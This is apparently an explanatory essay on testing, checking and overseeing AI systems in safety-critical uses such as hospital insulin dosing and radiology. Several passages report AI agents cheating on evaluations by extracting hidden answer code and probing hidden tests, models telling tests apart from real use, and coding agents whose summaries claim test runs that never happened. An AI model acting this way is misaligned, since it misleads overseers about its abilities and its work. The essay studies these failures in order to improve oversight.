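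A company that runs a model on its own computers can easily keep the version fixed, since it can use the same file for years. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier, who may change the model without changing its name. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) cite evidence of such changes, and they specified a dated version for their own measurements. They also note that a model may answer the same input differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

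An AI system's performance depends as much on its instructions as on the model. In another of Shin's tests, adding one question about the nodule to a neutral request cut reports of the urgent finding from 100% to nearly zero. The record of which version was used therefore has to include the instructions, the tools and any documents the system looks up. Changing any of these makes the system's earlier record weaker evidence of how it will perform, as a software update does for a car.

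### Copies that fail together

Identical copies of a model share all their faults, just as identical copies of a conventional program do. The shared faults are harder to see in models because some randomness usually goes into each answer, so two runs on the same task can look quite different. An engineer may therefore be tempted to run the agent several times and use the majority answer, even though every run has the same underlying faults.

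METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows why repeated attempts help less than one would hope. METR, a US research organisation that tests AI agents, runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that would take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, for an overall success rate of 50%. If failures were independent, ten attempts at a random task would all fail about once in 1,000 tasks. But because the agent consistently fails on about a third of the tasks, all ten attempts would fail about a third of the time.

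Models from different companies are more diverse, but they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. A second company's model is still a useful check, but like a second team's program, it shares some of the first one's mistakes.

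If 500 hospitals use the same model, an unusual scan that makes it fail at one will make it fail at all of them, so one hospital can report the failure and warn the other 499.

### What can check a language model

When the output is a number or a physical command, a conventional checker works as well as it did for the warehouse cart. For example, ordinary code can compare a proposed dose with a maximum. But nobody knows how to write a simple program that recognises every dangerous paragraph of medical advice or every dangerous mistake in a thousand lines of code. Automatic tests catch some programming mistakes, but they can miss others if nobody thought to test the right case.

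A second model can catch some of what the first leaves out. Shin gave 24 narrow reports by GPT-4o mini, together with the original descriptions, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an open-ended instruction to flag anything critical that the report had omitted. Claude restored the urgent finding, which was missing from all 24 reports, in every case. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result supports a catch rate of at least 88% in cases like these.

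The second model also raised false alerts on three of 24 cases that had no urgent finding. If one scan in 200 contains an urgent finding that the first report omits, the second model would give about five true alerts and 124 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only 4% of alerts would be true. A hospital might accept that if it has staff to answer the alerts.

Detecting a problem helps only if something then acts to correct it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. A language model annotated the full logs, so people still need to confirm these figures. A checker for an agent therefore needs to be able to block actions, as the cart's checker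 can, because sending the agent a warning may change nothing.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to an earlier saved version, a common remedy for computer faults, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent's state also can't unsend a message or reverse a payment.

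### Behaviour in tests and in use

Both conventional and learned controllers can behave differently in tests than in normal use. In 2015, Volkswagen was found to have programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers could eventually find that programming in the code. A learned system may pick up a similar difference in training without anyone intending it, and engineers will not find it by reading the code.

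Models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues mixed test prompts with records of ordinary use and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This removes the usual reason for assuming that the model behaves the same in real use as in tests, though it doesn't show that the model behaves worse.

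Agents also sometimes pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the agent extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR summarises an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40, when cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. An assessor who sees only the score can't tell how cheating was counted.

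The best substitute for a trustworthy test is evidence from real use. An employer can run the system on live cases without carrying out the actions it proposes, then compare them with what the staff did. Once the system is in service, somebody has to keep reviewing a random sample of its work, because its performance may no longer match the test results.

### Why a high score says little about rare failures

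Suppose that an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

If an AI agent gets 99.9% of steps right and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error. For a 99% chance, it would need to get 99.999% of steps right. But the errors may not be independent. If they came in bursts of ten, because one bad decision spoils the next nine steps, there would be a tenth as many bursts as errors, and about 90% of runs would be error-free at 99.9% accuracy. An agent that notices and corrects its own errors would also do better than 37%. The accuracy of single steps therefore doesn't determine how often a whole task fails, so an assessor needs results for whole tasks.

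The length of task an AI system can complete depends strongly on how reliably it must succeed. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's report of May 2026 put the horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. The intervals were wide, at 5 to 61 hours for the first estimate and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the second. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% thus cut the task length by a factor of about eight. Metavert adds that this gap is not closing as models improve.

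Safety-critical work needs far more than 80%. METR fits a type of curve that, drawn through those two points, has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/12)^{2/3}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task in hours. At 99% success it gives a task of about 45 seconds. This is only an illustration, since nothing guarantees that the curve holds so far from the data. METR itself declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

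The number of tasks in a test limits how low a failure rate it can establish. METR (2026) updated its suite to 228 tasks in January. If an agent completed all 228, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 tasks, it would have to complete about 30,000 without a failure, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones it would do in use. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and agents have done worse on messier ones.

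Capability scores are still useful for ruling systems out. An agent that fails a fifth of 90-minute tasks shouldn't run a plant unattended. A better score is a reason to examine the system more closely, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether the system fails once in a thousand cases or once in a million.

### People overseeing AI

Since neither tests nor checkers catch everything, many organisations ask a person to approve what the AI system produces. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works with an agent that writes code. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a mistake that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that passed the check, and the instructions warned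 that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic check, but only 35 of these efforts produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence and didn't realise what it meant. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

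A visible failure may make people check better, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

This result needs caution because the 11 tasks came from six people, and with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as about 40%. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Over the whole study, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. The result also differs from that of an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which one early failure made people check more for two hours. If the effect does fade after a single success, an employer can't rely on an occasional failure to keep its staff alert.

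Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that training should teach people which test would expose a particular mistake, since telling them to check more would have changed little.

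Many users of coding agents read the agent's summary of its work instead of the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions by real developers. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions the agent had taken. Some omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions, too many to list in a summary. The figure also doesn't show that the summaries were misleading. The share of actions omitted was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code.

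The more worrying examples are claims about actions the agent never took. In one summary, an agent claimed that all tests had passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. When an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. The data come from coding sessions, mostly with one product, Claude Code. A supervisor can address this problem by having ordinary software attach the relevant log entry to each claim and mark any claim that has none.

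Expertise doesn't fully protect people from bad AI advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which 457 US clinicians judged written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, but this did not significantly reduce the harm.

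On these figures, clinicians would do better with the advice on average as long as it was biased in fewer than about one case in five. That is a good argument for using it, but the advice might still be wrong nearly every time for the patients over 80. The harm may also have little to do with the advice coming from AI. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did about 40% worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a colleague.

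### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include safety components in electricity and water supply. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. For the uses the Act lists, these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate rules.

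Article 14 doesn't say what share of errors overseers have to catch. A provider could supply a clear display, a stop button and a warning about over-reliance, and the overseers might still miss most silent failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets a more useful standard by defining oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It also warns that poor oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

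Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among people who work on different timescales. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer watches for a slow decline over many reports, and a compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain the model. Each role fits what that person can observe. The radiologist sees the patient but sees too few cases to notice errors rising from 1% to 2%.

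ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, extends the car safety standards on malfunctions and on harm from systems that work as designed. Under it, developers must derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the whole vehicle. They must also specify and check the training and test data as they would any other engineered part, argue why the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. The document sets no general limit on error rates, so "developed to ISO/PAS 8800" describes how a system was developed, much as an ASIL does for software.

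The US Food and Drug Administration has gone furthest in regulating AI systems whose versions change. A manufacturer of a medical device with AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other changes that could significantly affect safety still need one. This suits a company that wants to retrain its model for a new type of scanner, but hardly one whose product depends on a general language model that another company replaces every few months.

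### One deployment, from role to withdrawal

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. An intensive care unit has 20 patients who receive insulin through a pump. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to damage the brain. Every hour a nurse measures each patient's blood sugar and sets the pump from a printed chart, which makes 480 doses a day. According to the hospital's records, 20 in 100,000 of these doses are dangerously high. The hospital is considering a learned model that is meant to keep blood sugar steadier.

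The hospital limits the model to an advisory role. The model may use fixed fields to propose a pump rate for an adult in this unit, and the nurse sets the pump. The hospital then lists the failures.

| Failure | Defence |
| --- | --- |
| The meter gives a false reading | Software asks for a second measurement after an implausible jump |
| The model proposes too much insulin | A checker blocks the proposal |
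| Tube feeding stops, so the patient needs less insulin | The checker reads the feeding pump and blocks any increase |
| The patient is outside the tested group | The software doesn't start |
| The supplier changes the model | The hospital runs its own copy and compares the file with the approved one |
| The nurse accepts a plausible but wrong dose | None that the hospital has measured |

The checker is ordinary code. It calculates the rate from the printed chart and blocks any proposal that exceeds this rate by more than a set margin or relies on an old measurement. The safe state is the chart, which the nurses already know. To keep them in practice, the unit works from the chart one day a week. The safety calculation uses a catch rate of zero for the nurses until the hospital has tested how many bad proposals they catch.

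The model first runs in the background for three months, making about 43,700 proposals that are neither shown to nurses nor carried out. Two pharmacists review the riskiest proposals and a random sample of the rest. If their review finds every dangerous proposal, and no more than three of them got past the checker, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the nurses' 20 in 100,000.

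The next stages start small because this evidence has two weaknesses. Since the patients receive the nurses' doses, the trial can't show what happens to a patient who follows the model's advice for three days. Decisions about the same patient also aren't independent. If an average patient stays three days, the trial covers about 600 patients, and a condition that affects one in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of not appearing.

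| Stage | Decisions | Condition for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent, 20 beds, three months | 43,700 | At most three dangerous proposals past the checker |
| Advice in four beds, six months, with a pharmacist reviewing every dose | 17,500 | None past the checker |
| Advice in 20 beds, one year | 175,000 | No withdrawal |
| Other hospitals | Varies | Each begins with its own silent period |

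Before the first patient receives a dose, the hospital writes down that it will withdraw the model if three dangerous proposals get past the checker in a block of 50,000 decisions. With 20 beds, a block takes about three and a half months. If the true rate is 1.6 in 100,000, the hospital has a 5% chance of withdrawing a good system in any block. If the true rate is as high as the nurses' rate, the chance of withdrawal is 99.7%.

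The hospital shouldn't have to wait for three dangerous doses before acting, so it also monitors the proposals that the checker blocks. If the checker normally blocks one in 200, it blocks about 17 a week. Twice as many in one week would almost never happen by chance. The hospital suspends the model after such a week, or after any serious injury from a dose the model proposed, until someone finds the reason. The hospital's safety officer, who has no part in the project, makes this decision and doesn't need the supplier's agreement.

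### The human alternative

A model with known failures may still be safer than the people it would assist or replace. Suppose the silent trial finds 8 dangerous proposals in 100,000, and the checker catches 80% of them. The same checker could test the doses that nurses choose from the chart. It might catch 90% of the dangerous ones, because many are simple slips such as a misplaced decimal point.

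| Who chooses the dose | Dangerous doses per 100,000 without the checker | With the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse with chart | 20 | 2 |
| Model | 8 | 1.6 |

The checker alone would cut the nurses' dangerous doses by 90%, without any AI. A supplier could truthfully claim that its model with the checker causes 92% fewer than nurses do now, but the difference between 2 dangerous doses and 1.6 is too small to confirm. A reliable comparison would take the unit about a century of decisions by each method. The hospital should install the checker regardless, and adopt the model only if it brings another benefit, such as steadier blood sugar or more time for the nurses.

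Some AI systems have outperformed existing human practice in trials. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software scored every scan for risk, and most low-risk scans went to a single radiologist. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more frequent with AI, at about 1.6 per 1,000 women compared with 1.8, according to results published in 2026.

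Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports using the software alongside a radiologist, but not on its own. The trial also took place in ordinary clinics and compared the outcome that matters with what would have happened under their usual practice, which an accuracy score for the software could not have done.

The case for AI is strongest where the alternative is a long wait. Suppose a small hospital has no radiologist on duty at night, and a model detects nine in ten brain bleeds. The model would be a poor substitute for a radiologist, but if it is used only to move suspicious scans to the front of a remote radiologist's queue, nine in ten patients with a bleed get an earlier diagnosis. The tenth waits about as long as before, provided no doctor assumes an unflagged scan is clear.
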